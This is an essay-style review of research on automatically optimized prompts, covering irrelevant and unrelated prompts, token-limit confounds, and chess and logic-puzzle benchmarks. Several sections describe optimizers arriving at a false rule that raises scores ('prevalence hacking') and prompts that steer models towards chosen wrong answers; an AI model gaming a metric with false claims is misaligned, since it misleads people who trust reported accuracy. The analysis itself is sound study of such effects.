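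Webson and Pavlick found little evidence that models use instructions as people do. Their experiments are weaker evidence about learned prompts, because the solved examples could teach the task regardless of the template's wording. Training on those examples also changed the weights of every model except GPT-3. All of these models are long out of date, and the T0++ result suggests that more training on instructions makes a model more sensitive to their meaning.

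The conclusion also depended on the assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this with online workers in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. They collected 597 responses and excluded 93 participants who had answered too quickly. Each worker saw the test item first, so they had no examples to learn from. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so a yes or no showed which task the worker had done.

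People ignored irrelevant instructions but followed misleading ones. When the words between the two sentences were a remark about Middle English grammar, workers judged the inference correctly 79% of the time, and four models scored between 67% and 83%. When the instruction asked whether the two sentences had the same meaning, workers answered that question and scored 0% on inference. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on the same items, so they had judged the inference instead. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern than the other models, though its results varied widely. These models, too, are several generations old.

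It is unsurprising when a model does well despite an irrelevant prompt, because the test item usually makes the task obvious. Someone who hears a remark about the weather and then reads a word problem about apples will still count the apples. It is harder to explain why an irrelevant prompt would do better than a relevant one.

### Vectors that read as unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), but in prompts that are not text. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. In a continuous prompt, training adjusts the vectors directly, so they need not match any real word. One way to read such a prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose vector is closest.

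Khashabi and colleagues trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 to do a task well while staying close to a text of their choice. They minimized

$$\ell(p)+\gamma\, d(p,t),$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $d(p,t)$ is the distance between the prompt and the vectors of the chosen text $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how much that distance counts. They used five classification tasks and 62 unrelated texts, including instructions for other tasks and a line of computer code. Depending on the task, the resulting prompts shared between 86% and 98% of their words with the chosen text, and accuracy was only 0.6% to 2.3% lower than without the constraint. Choosing a true description of the task instead of an unrelated text did not reduce the loss, which averaged about 1.5% either way.

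This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same closest word, and the model responds to the exact vector. The experiment is a good reason to distrust word-by-word translations of continuous prompts, at least for models like GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It does not show that a plain-English prompt can be about anything at all and still raise scores, because with a text prompt the model receives exactly the words that a person reads.

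### Searching for unrelated prompts

Batorski and colleagues used prompts in plain English. They instructed their optimizer model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write system prompts with no connection to the benchmark, preferably in a mysterious or ritual tone. Each prompt still had to tell the target model to answer the user's question and to end with a line in a fixed format. A filter then rejected any prompt that contained a forbidden word. For mathematics, the forbidden words included "equation", "calculate" and "number".

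The search began with 24 prompts and went through three rounds of rewriting. In each round, the target model ran the prompts on new training items and a sample of earlier items, and the optimizer model wrote 24 variations on the best five prompts. The choice among the finalists was based on validation-set scores, and the reported scores come from a separate test set. The comparison included seven general-purpose prompts and PromptWizard, an optimizer that is given information about the task.

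| Target model | Step-by-step request | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks, three of which had small test sets. The reported percentages are consistent with 100 problems for MATH500, 90 questions for GPQA and 50 for MuSR. A difference between two of the averages therefore has a standard error of about 2 points. The unrelated prompts clearly beat PromptWizard only on the largest model, and clearly beat the step-by-step request only on the two larger ones. On the smallest model, the step-by-step request scored slightly higher. The comparison did not include an empty system prompt or a simple request for a short answer, so we can't tell how much the unrelated content added to either.

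### Answers that run out of space

Most of the general-purpose prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning, and the 256-token limit allows only about 200 words. Batorski and colleagues gave their hand-written prompts the same "Final Answer:" line so that differences in parsing would not distort the results, but a response that reaches the limit before that line has no answer to mark.

Some of the scores are very low for a model as capable as Qwen3.5. Its developer, Qwen, reports 86.1% on MMLU-Pro and 85.5% on the Diamond subset of GPQA. With the step-by-step request, Batorski and colleagues measured 41.9% on MMLU-Pro and 33.3% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. The figures are not directly comparable, because Qwen3.5 by default reasons at length before answering, and Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for most questions. Still, a gap this large suggests that the experiment allowed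 the model too few tokens.

A rough calculation shows how many unfinished responses it would take to explain the gains. If a share $q$ of responses contains a readable answer, and a share $a$ of those answers is correct, the score is

$$S=qa.$$

The last column of the table gives the share of step-by-step responses that would have to run out of space to produce the whole difference. This assumes that every response under the unrelated prompt finished and that finished answers were equally accurate under both prompts.

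| Benchmark | Step-by-step request | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt | Unfinished share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 83.1 | 83.1 | 92.0 | 10% |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 33.0 | 33.3 | 46.0 | 28% |
| MedQA, medical exams | 73.5 | 82.3 | 88.1 | 17% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 33.3 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 39% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 95.8 | 96.1 | 95.7 | None |
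| MuSR, murder mysteries | 58.0 | 71.3 | 69.3 | 16% |
| MMLU-Pro, exams in many subjects | 41.9 | 60.2 | 67.1 | 38% |

A length limit would produce roughly this pattern. Scores don't rise on easy science questions, which need little working, and some of the largest proportional gains are on difficult questions that need a lot.

Shares of this size occur in practice. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three ordinary optimizers on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model and a 200-token limit. The seed prompt required the model to return only a JSON object. Under the optimized prompts, the model often wrote out its reasoning before producing the object, and many responses hit the limit first. When Han and Kim reran the same prompts with a 1,024-token limit, every response finished.

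| Prompt | No readable answer at 200 tokens | Exact answers at 200 tokens | Exact answers at 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.7% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| GEPA | 27.5% | 53.6% | 62.2% |
| MIPROv2 | 47.0% | 40.6% | 63.9% |
| TextGrad | 13.9% | 51.7% | 54.9% |

MIPROv2's prompts went from the worst of the three optimizers' prompts to the best without any change in wording. Batorski and colleagues report no test with a higher limit. Rerunning their prompts with a higher limit would be the simplest way to find out how much of the gain depends on short answers.

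### Evidence for and against the length explanation

Some of Batorski and colleagues' own results point towards length and format. They also searched for one prompt per model that would work on all seven benchmarks. The best one they found for the 27B model is a literal instruction about how to answer, an "Output Filter Directive" that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and leaves only an option label or a value. It averaged 73.3%, the same as the seven separate prompts about scrolls and star charts.

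In another test, they replaced most of the wording with gibberish. On GPQA, the 27B model scored 55.2% with gibberish and 54.4% with coherent unrelated prompts. But the published example still contains some English, including "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "Do not write more" and the line that fixes the answer format. Batorski and colleagues conclude that structural constraints alone can improve accuracy, which fits the explanation from length. (Unreadable strings that reproduce the output of a known prompt are a separate finding, covered later.)

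Format may also account for some of the poor transfer between benchmarks. On GSM8K, OLMo scored 89.7% with the prompts found on that benchmark and 84.8% with those found on MATH500, but only 14.2% with those found on MedQA. MedQA answers are option letters and GSM8K answers are numbers, so a prompt that asks for a letter would ruin the GSM8K score. Poor transfer between models is harder to explain by format. The smallest Qwen model scored 37.8% on GSM8K with the unrelated prompts found for OLMo, compared with 53.2% with those found for Qwen itself. Gong and Wen note that ordinary optimized prompts also often lose their advantage on another benchmark or model.

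Other results fit less well. The published MATH500 prompt for the 27B model gives it the role of a scribe in a candlelit room and asks for a narrative about forbidden knowledge. Writing that story would have used up the model's 256 tokens, yet it scored 46.0% with this prompt, compared with 33.0% for the step-by-step request. It may have solved the problems without writing the story, but Batorski and colleagues do not report response lengths. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the test set had only 100 problems.

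Not every unrelated prompt works. When a 4B model wrote the prompts, the 27B model scored 79.3% on GSM8K, lower than with the step-by-step request. On MuSR, the smallest model scored close to chance when given only the format line. Batorski and colleagues added the other parts of a prompt one at a time and found that a role, a duty and a tone of voice improved accuracy, and that a list of prohibitions then gave the largest gain. Their test can't show that accuracy drops whenever any part is missing, as they claim, because it adds the parts in a single order, and two of the parts lowered accuracy when they were added.

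Format can affect measured accuracy even when the model has enough room to finish its answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 paraphrased prompts on each of six benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. But all 12 prompts were about the task, and even a more lenient judge can't mark an answer as correct if the model never reached it.

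In an extreme example from *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), an optimized prompt raised small models' output accuracy from 0% to 34.27%, mostly by getting them to answer in the required structure. But in *From Monolithic to Modular*, removing the format rules from optimized prompts lowered scores by only 0.035 on average, slightly more than the 0.029 lost by removing the sentence that assigns the model a role. Format can therefore explain a large gain on one task and almost none on another.

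### Prompts that describe the task in disguise

The word filter removes a subject's vocabulary but not its structure. The MMLU-Pro prompt for OLMo is about a bridge builder who has six beams, five of them defective, and must choose the one that will hold. It is easy to read as a description of a multiple-choice question. Batorski and colleagues interpret another of their prompts this way, with its four catalog cards standing for the four answer options. Sometimes task vocabulary remains too. The MuSR prompt for the 27B model contains the sentence "Identify the correct vector", although the optimizer model's published instructions are to avoid the word "correct".

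To check that the prompts were unrelated to the tasks, Batorski and colleagues converted each prompt and each task description into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were. The unrelated prompts scored about as low as random texts, including one about restoring a lighthouse lens. This shows that the prompts do not share a topic with the task, but the comparison would not detect a request for a brief answer, which suits every benchmark without resembling any task description. A better control would be to add the same format line to the random texts and run them on the benchmarks.

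In a second set of experiments, the search rewarded particular kinds of answer, and the resulting prompts disguise the instruction even less. One prompt that leads models to pick option A casts the model as the "Sentinel of the First Breath" and describes the first option as "the only presence felt". A prompt for prime numbers asks for a result that can't be "arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to a definition of a prime.

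| Goal | Target model | Direct command | Prompt from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, GPQA | Qwen3.5 27B | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Option A, OpenBookQA | OLMo 3 7B | 24.4% | 73.7% |
| A wrong answer, OpenBookQA | OLMo 3 7B | 86.6% | 46.4% |
| A wrong answer, OpenBookQA | Qwen3.5 27B | 92.0% | 81.0% |
| An even number, GSM8K | Qwen3.5 27B | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| A prime number, GSM8K | Qwen3.5 27B | 65.7% | 15.4% |
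| A number below 10, GSM8K | Qwen3.5 27B | 78.0% | 18.3% |

The riddles worked best for option A. Meaning clearly mattered there, because gibberish prompts led the 27B model to choose A on only 56.7% of GPQA questions. On the three number goals, direct commands did better than the riddles in six of the twelve comparisons, including every one with the two larger models. Batorski and colleagues give no figures for an ordinary prompt, so 15.4% may simply be the usual share of GSM8K answers that are prime. Their prompts for wrong answers on GPQA produced errors 72% to 81% of the time, but random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time. The strongest evidence of steering towards wrong answers comes from OpenBookQA, where the 27B model normally gets about 96% right. It got 81% wrong with one of these prompts, and even more wrong with the direct command.

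### Whether ordinary optimizers produce such prompts

Batorski and colleagues instructed their optimizer model to avoid the task in the prompts it wrote. Their results show that some unrelated prompts score well, but not that a search would find one without that instruction. The error feedback in GEPA and similar optimizers steers each rewrite towards the task.

The best-known case of an ordinary optimizer producing a prompt about something other than the task comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024). Battle and Gollapudi used an optimizer from DSPy, a software library for building and tuning prompts, and let Llama 2 70B improve its own prompt for the math benchmark GSM8K. Nobody had asked for anything unusual, but the winning system message began "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence", and the model was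 supposed to start its answer as a captain's log. Battle and Gollapudi suggest that an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematics.

Their table does not support that. The prompt scored 66% on the 50 questions used to optimize it, which could be due to luck in the selection, but only 52% on 50 evaluation questions. With no system message, the model got 60% of those evaluation questions right, and all 60 hand-written messages that Battle and Gollapudi tried scored between 56% and 68%. The difference between 52% and 60% is only four questions, so the Star Trek prompt may not have hurt, but there is no sign that it helped.

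Han and Kim's optimized prompts stayed on topic, and in 61 of 63 checks they still contained the key phrase of a requirement from the seed prompt. They usually kept the instruction to output only a JSON object, but at the higher token limit, between 26% and 62% of responses opened with written reasoning, depending on the optimizer, compared with 3% under the seed prompt. Han and Kim think this reasoning may have raised the scores, though they did not test its effect separately. If they are right, part of the gain came from responses that broke an instruction in the prompt.

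A better score is therefore not evidence that a prompt's content is relevant, even when the prompt is about the right subject. Sound advice on algebra could raise a mathematics score just by making the answers shorter, longer, or easier for a program to read. Giummarra and colleagues' prompt for competition mathematics seems to have worked largely this way. To attribute the gain to the advice itself, a researcher would have to compare the prompt with an unrelated text that has the same format rules and leads to answers of similar length, and give the model enough room to finish its answers with both.

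## A false rule that raised accuracy on logic puzzles

A learned prompt can also be relevant to the task but false. Melcer and colleagues examined a prompt that had done unusually well on logic puzzles and tested each of its eight sections separately. They singled out the third section as affecting accuracy. It warns the target model never to accept "unknown" too early, because "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". This is false, since some of the puzzles leave a character's status open, and "unknown" is then the correct answer.

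### Puzzles with and without a solution

The puzzles come from Web of Lies, a task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning problems for language models. Every character either always tells the truth or always lies. The model must say whether each of three named characters tells the truth, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". In a very simple case, the puzzle states that Charlie lies, Bob says that Charlie tells the truth, and Alice says that Bob lies. Bob's statement is false, so Bob lies and Alice tells the truth.

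The actual puzzles have many more characters, and some of the statements are about groups. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) includes a prompt for the same task with a worked example. In the example, Dallas tells the truth. Marlon and Disha call each other liars, so exactly one of them is truthful. Ryan says that exactly one of Dallas, Marlon and Disha tells the truth. The true number is two, so Ryan is lying. A solver can work this out without knowing whether Marlon or Disha is the liar. But if the question is whether Marlon tells the truth, and nothing else in the puzzle settles it, the answer is "unknown".

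Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the target model. They note that undecidable characters are uncommon in the task and that the model was usually wrong when it answered "unknown".

### From one wrong solution to a general rule

Melcer and colleagues' optimizer works in the three steps described earlier, which are feedback on the answers, feedback on the prompt, and a rewrite. In what they call direct evaluation, the feedback starts from a fixed template that includes the answer from the key. The run that produced the successful prompt instead used a second language model, the critic, which judged each answer without seeing the correct one and wrote a justification and a score between 0 and 100. The answer key was used only to improve the critic's prompt, so a mistake by the critic could pass directly into the prompt for solving puzzles.

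Melcer and colleagues traced the false rule to the batch where it began. The target model had answered "unknown" throughout. For one puzzle, the critic gave a score of 0 and offered as correct a solution in which Raymond, Murphy and Sima all tell the truth, although the status of one of them can't be determined. The score was probably fair, since "unknown" for all three would be wrong if the other two have definite answers. The error was in the critic's solution, and each later step made that error broader or more emphatic.

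| Stage | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Critic's evaluation | A claim that this puzzle has a definite answer for all three people |
| Feedback on the answers | "these logic puzzles are designed to have definitive answers" |
| Feedback on the prompt | Advice to emphasize this strongly |
| First prompt with the rule | "IMPORTANT: These puzzles are designed to have definitive answers" |
| Prompt two rewrites later | "CRITICAL: These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers" |

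The feedback on the answers also contained an accurate rule: answer "unknown" only after confirming that the puzzle gives too little information. A version of this rule remained in the final prompt alongside the false one, and the two conflict. The prompt's closing paragraph allows "unknown" once every approach has failed, but then requires the model to determine the status of everyone in the question.

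This mistake would have been harder to make with direct evaluation, because the template would have shown "unknown" as the correct answer for one of the characters. The critic's version had no such check. The remaining safeguard was validation. At each step, the optimizer wrote three candidate prompts, tested them on 50 other puzzles, and adopted the best one if it beat the current prompt. Because validation measures accuracy, a false rule that raises accuracy will pass.

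Validation may even have made such a prompt easier to find. In a follow-up on the same task, Melcer and colleagues ran 40 searches that adopted every rewrite without testing it, and 15 searches with validation for each number of candidates per step from one to five. With one candidate, validation can only reject a bad rewrite, and it brought no significant improvement. With five, it brought a clear improvement, one that large being expected by chance alone about once in 700 experiments. So the benefit seems to come mainly from having more chances to find a strong prompt. Melcer and colleagues suggest that in some settings the strong prompts contain rules like this.

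### Testing the sections one at a time

The prompt has seven numbered sections and a closing reminder. Most of it reads like sensible advice on solving puzzles, such as making a table of who is lying, writing small truth tables for statements about groups, recording all the reasoning, and doing a final check against every statement. A reader might well guess that one of these raised the score.

Melcer and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation, one leaving out a single section of the eight and the other keeping only a single section. They ran each version five times on the test set of 120 puzzles. The two kinds of ablation can give different results. If two sections contain the same advice, leaving out either one may change nothing, because the other still provides it. A section that is useful only in combination with others will do little on its own. Melcer and colleagues identify only the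 third section as having an effect.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the false claim, because the third section also recommends a sound way to solve these puzzles: assuming that someone is a liar, following the consequences, and rejecting the assumption if they contradict each other. The false claim also appears in the seventh section and the closing reminder, so removing the third section does not remove it. A better test would change only that claim, wherever it occurs, and count how many "unknown" answers the model gives with and without it. Melcer and colleagues report accuracy but not this count. Their explanation that the rule works by suppressing "unknown" is plausible, given how often that answer was wrong.

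Responses cut off at the token limit are unlikely to explain this result, although they complicated the experiment on unrelated prompts. The 9,600 responses (16 versions × 5 runs × 120 puzzles) used a published total of 18.6 million output tokens, an average of about 1,900 each, and the limit was 5,000. Some individual responses may still have reached it.

The effect of a section also depends on the task. In the ablations in *From Monolithic to Modular*, removing the sentence that assigns the model a role raised the score on one dataset by 0.021 and lowered it on another by 0.074. The third section of the Web of Lies prompt could likewise lower accuracy on other kinds of puzzles.

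### Prevalence hacking

Melcer and colleagues call the rule a form of prevalence hacking. The term describes a strongly worded instruction never to give a rare answer, which raises the score because it helps with the common ones. Let $a$ be the number of solvable puzzles that the model wrongly abandons as "unknown", $s$ the share of these that it solves once the rule is in place, and $u$ the number of undecidable puzzles that it used to get right. If the model obeys the rule completely, the number of correct answers changes by

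$$\Delta = a\,s-u.$$

The numbers in this table are invented, and each row describes a set of 100 puzzles.

| Set of puzzles | Wrongly abandoned ($a$) | Share now solved ($s$) | Undecidable, formerly right ($u$) | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few undecidable | 30 | 1/2 | 10 | +5 |
| Many undecidable | 10 | 1/2 | 40 | −35 |

The same sentence raises the number of correct answers by five in the first set and lowers it by 35 in the second. Much as in Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, the net gain in the first set combines changes in both directions, with 15 puzzles going from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. All 10 of those losses are on undecidable puzzles.

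A held-out test set from the same source as the training puzzles has roughly the same proportion of undecidable puzzles, so the rule helps there too and the test doesn't reveal this weakness. By the definitions used so far, the prompt is readable and effective but inaccurate. It may also be partly faithful. If the model does give up less often, the command in the third section changes behavior as its wording indicates, even though the reason given for it is false.

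The value of $s$ depends on what the model does instead of giving up. A blind guess would be right half the time if the model had been unsure about only one of the three characters, but only one time in eight if it had answered "unknown" for all three. With 30 abandoned puzzles of the second kind, guessing would solve about four and the rule would still lose ten, for a net loss of about six. To gain on such puzzles, the model would have to reason further and find the answers. A false statement could therefore lead to better reasoning on the puzzles that have a solution, but accuracy alone can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning rather than luck.

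When a prompt only makes a model more or less willing to give a certain answer, it trades one kind of error for another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives an example from a system that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers compared their original prompt with eight others they wrote by hand, some with added instructions to correct observed mistakes. Prompts that missed fewer attacks raised more false alarms, in a nearly linear trade-off, and none of the eight beat the original on both kinds of error. But if most of the test cases had been attacks, a prompt that flagged almost everything would have had the highest accuracy.

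### A more accurate rule that worked less well

Runs with direct evaluation typically produced a softer rule, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". This is better advice, and it remains correct when a puzzle has no solution. But Melcer and colleagues observed that the model often followed it only in part, giving up early and answering "unknown", which lowered the test score. They do not report a separate measurement of this behavior, so the observation is weaker evidence than the ablation.

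One likely reason is that the model can obey a ban on "unknown" just by avoiding the word, while the softer rule requires it to judge whether it has tried enough approaches, which it was already doing badly. If so, the false rule's exaggeration compensates for the model's poor judgment, and a model that could tell when a puzzle was undecidable would do better with a true rule.

Prompts for another model show a similar pattern. Sayana and colleagues compared GEPA with their own method on Web of Lies, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target model. Their method uses reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to write the prompts. They published several of the prompts in full.

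| Prompt | Treatment of "unknown" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, start | Allowed after all deductions fail | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | Allowed if the status can't be concluded | 67% |
| GEPA | Allowed only after proving that at least two complete solutions exist | 67.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | Not mentioned | 90% |

GEPA's prompt specifies exactly when "unknown" is correct. The best prompt omits that possibility, and its last step converts every result into "yes" or "no". A model that followed it strictly would behave as if every puzzle had a solution, though the prompt doesn't claim this.

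Sayana and colleagues offer another explanation for the 90%. The best prompt gives a definite procedure: start from a person whose status is certain, find a group statement about that person and a linked pair, use it to settle the speaker's status, and repeat. GEPA's prompt instead asks the model to set up equations and keep several hypothetical cases in mind, which they think is harder for a language model over a long text. Both differences could matter, but Sayana and colleagues did not test them separately. The test set also had fewer than 50 puzzles. If the model had stopped answering "unknown", a score of 90% would mean that at most about a tenth of these puzzles required that answer. Adding only GEPA's definition of "unknown" to the best prompt would help separate the two explanations.

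### Training on wrong answers

The Web of Lies prompt was one case in a larger set of experiments by Melcer and colleagues. They wanted to know whether written feedback behaves like a gradient, as the name of the method suggests. For a prompt $\theta$, an answer $\hat y$ and an error $\mathcal{L}$, the analogy relies on the chain rule of calculus:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \theta}.$$

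Feedback on the answer corresponds to the first factor, and asking how the prompt should change to produce a better answer corresponds to multiplying by the second. In numerical training, a wrong answer key makes the gradient point in the wrong direction. If the analogy holds, wrong answers in the training set should do serious damage.

Melcer and colleagues tested this on Web of Lies, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and on Multistep Arithmetic, which consists of calculations with specially defined operators. Each search used 30 training items, three per step for ten steps. To create wrong answers, they shifted the answer key to the next option in GPQA, generated a random answer in Web of Lies, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer in Multistep Arithmetic. They ran 30 searches per setting without validation and five per setting with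 it.

Wrong answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons with direct evaluation, or in 12 more with a critic. Melcer and colleagues calculate that a comparison with 30 searches on each side had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, which they define as 0.8 standard deviations of the variation between runs. With five searches, the chance was only 12%. The results without validation are therefore fairly good evidence against a large loss, but not against a small one, and the validated results are weak evidence either way. More runs would have been expensive, since the published experiments already cost about $42,500 at list prices.

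Melcer and colleagues found one sign that correct answers matter for choosing between prompts. One of the two optimizers they tested did worse on arithmetic when the validation answers were wrong as well as the training answers. They treat this result as exploratory, and it only just reached their threshold for significance.

On Web of Lies, searches without validation produced significantly worse prompts when the feedback contained no answer key than when it contained the correct one. There was no significant loss on the other two tasks. The rule about "unknown" suggests why a missing key did more harm than a wrong one. If the random keys used "yes", "no" and "unknown" equally often, two thirds of their entries were "yes" or "no", so a model that answered "unknown" for everyone would still receive feedback that it did so too often. Without a key, the feedback would not show this. Melcer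 and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their general account of what these prompts learn.

They think the optimizer mostly learns the task's format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, avoiding "unknown", or keeping answers short enough to finish. It rarely learns anything from the content of a particular question. A wrong answer key teaches these habits nearly as well as a correct one.

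Melcer and colleagues asked a language model to improve a prompt's quality and accuracy without using any training items. The new prompts raised scores on GPQA and arithmetic but did not help on Web of Lies, and without validation they appear to have lowered the score there. Merely rephrasing the prompt had no significant benefit on any task. These results provide some support for the idea that the useful lesson on Web of Lies was that "unknown" is usually wrong, since a model could hardly guess this from the seed prompt.

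### Other tests of the gradient analogy

If feedback worked like a gradient, the chain of steps should also matter. Melcer and colleagues replaced the chain with a single request to rewrite the prompt in light of the evaluation. The chain did significantly better only on Web of Lies without validation, where chance would produce a difference that large about four times in a thousand. On arithmetic without validation, the single request may even have been better.

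Melcer and colleagues also extended the search to 100 steps, or ten passes through the 30 training items, with five runs for each task. Accuracy on the training items was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first, whereas many passes over a small training set cause a neural network to overfit. When the answer key was wrong throughout, the learned prompts did not lead the model to reproduce the wrong answers.

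A prompt can store answers, as the research agent's did. Whether it does probably depends on the instructions to the optimizer model, since GEPA's instructions call for specific facts, while Melcer and colleagues ask only for an improved prompt.

*STEVE* (2026) reports results that fit the analogy better in one respect, because the choice of items mattered a great deal. One round of feedback on items the model had got wrong raised accuracy considerably, but one round on items it had got right lowered it sharply. Repeated rounds on difficult items alone also made performance worse, whereas Melcer and colleagues saw stable accuracy over 100 steps.

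The analogy also helps little when a prompt has to serve several goals at once. Numerical gradients for different goals can conflict, but the mathematical methods for reconciling them work on vectors and do not apply to written criticism. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) optimized prompts for a language model that grades texts on several criteria. When the feedback had to cover the criteria jointly, its rating for focus on the task fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. Even so, textual-gradient methods often produce better prompts.

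Most of Melcer and colleagues' evidence comes from a single target model, which Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists as retired on February 19, 2026. They warn that their results may not apply to later models. Their results already differ from those of Yang and colleagues, who worked with models from 2023 and found that prompts kept improving over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suspect that newer models write a fairly complete prompt at the first attempt, which leaves less for later steps to add. The benefit of the false rule may also be limited to models of that period. The rule helped a model that gave up too easily, but a model that rarely gives up on solvable puzzles would gain little from it and would still get the undecidable ones wrong.

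## Chess prompts: general guidance, solved examples and transfer

A learned prompt can contain true and relevant advice that the search did not discover. "Look at checks first" is standard advice for chess beginners, and a language model could add it to a chess prompt without seeing any puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six prompt optimizers on eight target models. The largest gain, from 26.30% to 33.87% of puzzles solved, came from prompts made up mostly of solved positions. One of these prompts, which they print in full, contains no chess advice.

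Chess suits this question because a chess engine can check any move, and a person who knows the game can check any piece of advice. New test positions are also easy to make. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a separate benchmark, uses the engine Stockfish to generate positions that appear nowhere else and have a single best move. Lesort and colleagues instead took 1,118 puzzles from the public database of the chess site Lichess, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That could raise every score but would not obviously favor one prompt over another.

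### Six optimizers and eight models

Lesort and colleagues split the puzzles into 559 for training and 559 for testing. The target model receives the position in a compact text code, along with the side to move and a list of legal moves, and must reply with one move. Some puzzles require up to five moves. The model sees each position separately and must find every move to get credit. All the searches began with the sentence "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Lesort and colleagues ran each optimizer three times on each model, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimizer model where one was needed.

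The optimizers differ in what they can change. GEPA and COPRO rewrite only the instructions, and COPRO works from scores without written feedback. BootstrapFewShot (BFS) and BootstrapRandomSearch (BRS) keep the seed sentence and add solved puzzles as demonstrations. BFS adds whatever solved puzzles it has collected, while BRS tries several sets and keeps the one that scores best. MIPROv2 and SIMBA can change both instructions and examples. SIMBA has the target model attempt training puzzles several times and compares the successes with the failures. It then writes a rule or adds a successful answer as an example.

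| Target model | Seed | Examples (BFS) | Examples (BRS) | Instructions (GEPA) | Both (SIMBA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 8.8* | 9.3* | Not run |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 9.5* | 9.8* | 10.4* | 9.4* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 16.3* | 15.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 32.4* | 33.2* | 27.0 | 33.9* |
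| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 23.2 | Seed returned | 31.5 | Seed returned |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 32.7 |

The figures are average percentages of test puzzles solved, and an asterisk marks a significant gain over the seed. Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimizer. Some prompts lowered scores, and the largest loss, 8.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna with BFS's examples, was bigger than the largest gain. BRS and SIMBA found no prompt for Luna that beat the seed in their own tests, so they returned the seed.

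Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. An optimizer had changed the prompt in 43 combinations, so about two would have passed the 5% threshold by chance. Fourteen passed, so the gains are very unlikely to all be accidental, though any single one might be.

Some of the significant gains are also tiny. COPRO raised Jev's score from 7.27% to 7.69%, or by two or three puzzles out of 559. This gain is significant because repeated runs with the seed gave almost identical scores. The test compares the gain with the variation between runs but doesn't account for the choice of puzzles, so a difference this small could easily disappear on another set. Flash Lite's gain of 7.57 points, or about 42 puzzles, is much less likely to disappear.

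### A prompt with no advice in it

Lesort and colleagues took the prompts from the best optimizer for each model and measured the share of characters in each of four categories: formatting instructions, chess instructions, examples and persona (text that gives the model a role). A language model labeled each sentence of the instructions, and solved positions automatically counted as examples.

SIMBA's three prompts for Flash Lite averaged 930 characters, of which about 78% were examples and 22% were chess instructions. The GEPA prompts that did best on four other models were longer, with averages between 2,109 and 3,626 characters. They consisted of long chess instructions, formatting rules and a persona.

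The printed SIMBA prompt has 901 characters and consists of the seed sentence and three solved positions, with no new advice. The label "chess instructions" must therefore cover the seed sentence, which only asks for the best move. That sentence makes up 6% of this prompt, but the average across SIMBA's three prompts is 22%, so at least one of the other two must contain more written instruction.

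Two of the three examples give the move by its starting and ending squares, "f8g8" and "g3g2". The third gives "Re3+", the notation used in chess books. SIMBA probably copied an answer the model had written that way. The scorer accepts both notations, so the search would not have penalized the inconsistency.

Since this prompt differs from the seed only in its examples, comparing their scores is already an ablation. Lesort and colleagues don't give the prompt's own score, but the three runs have a mean of 33.87 and a standard deviation of 1.03. Among $n$ numbers with sample standard deviation $s$, none can be further from the mean than

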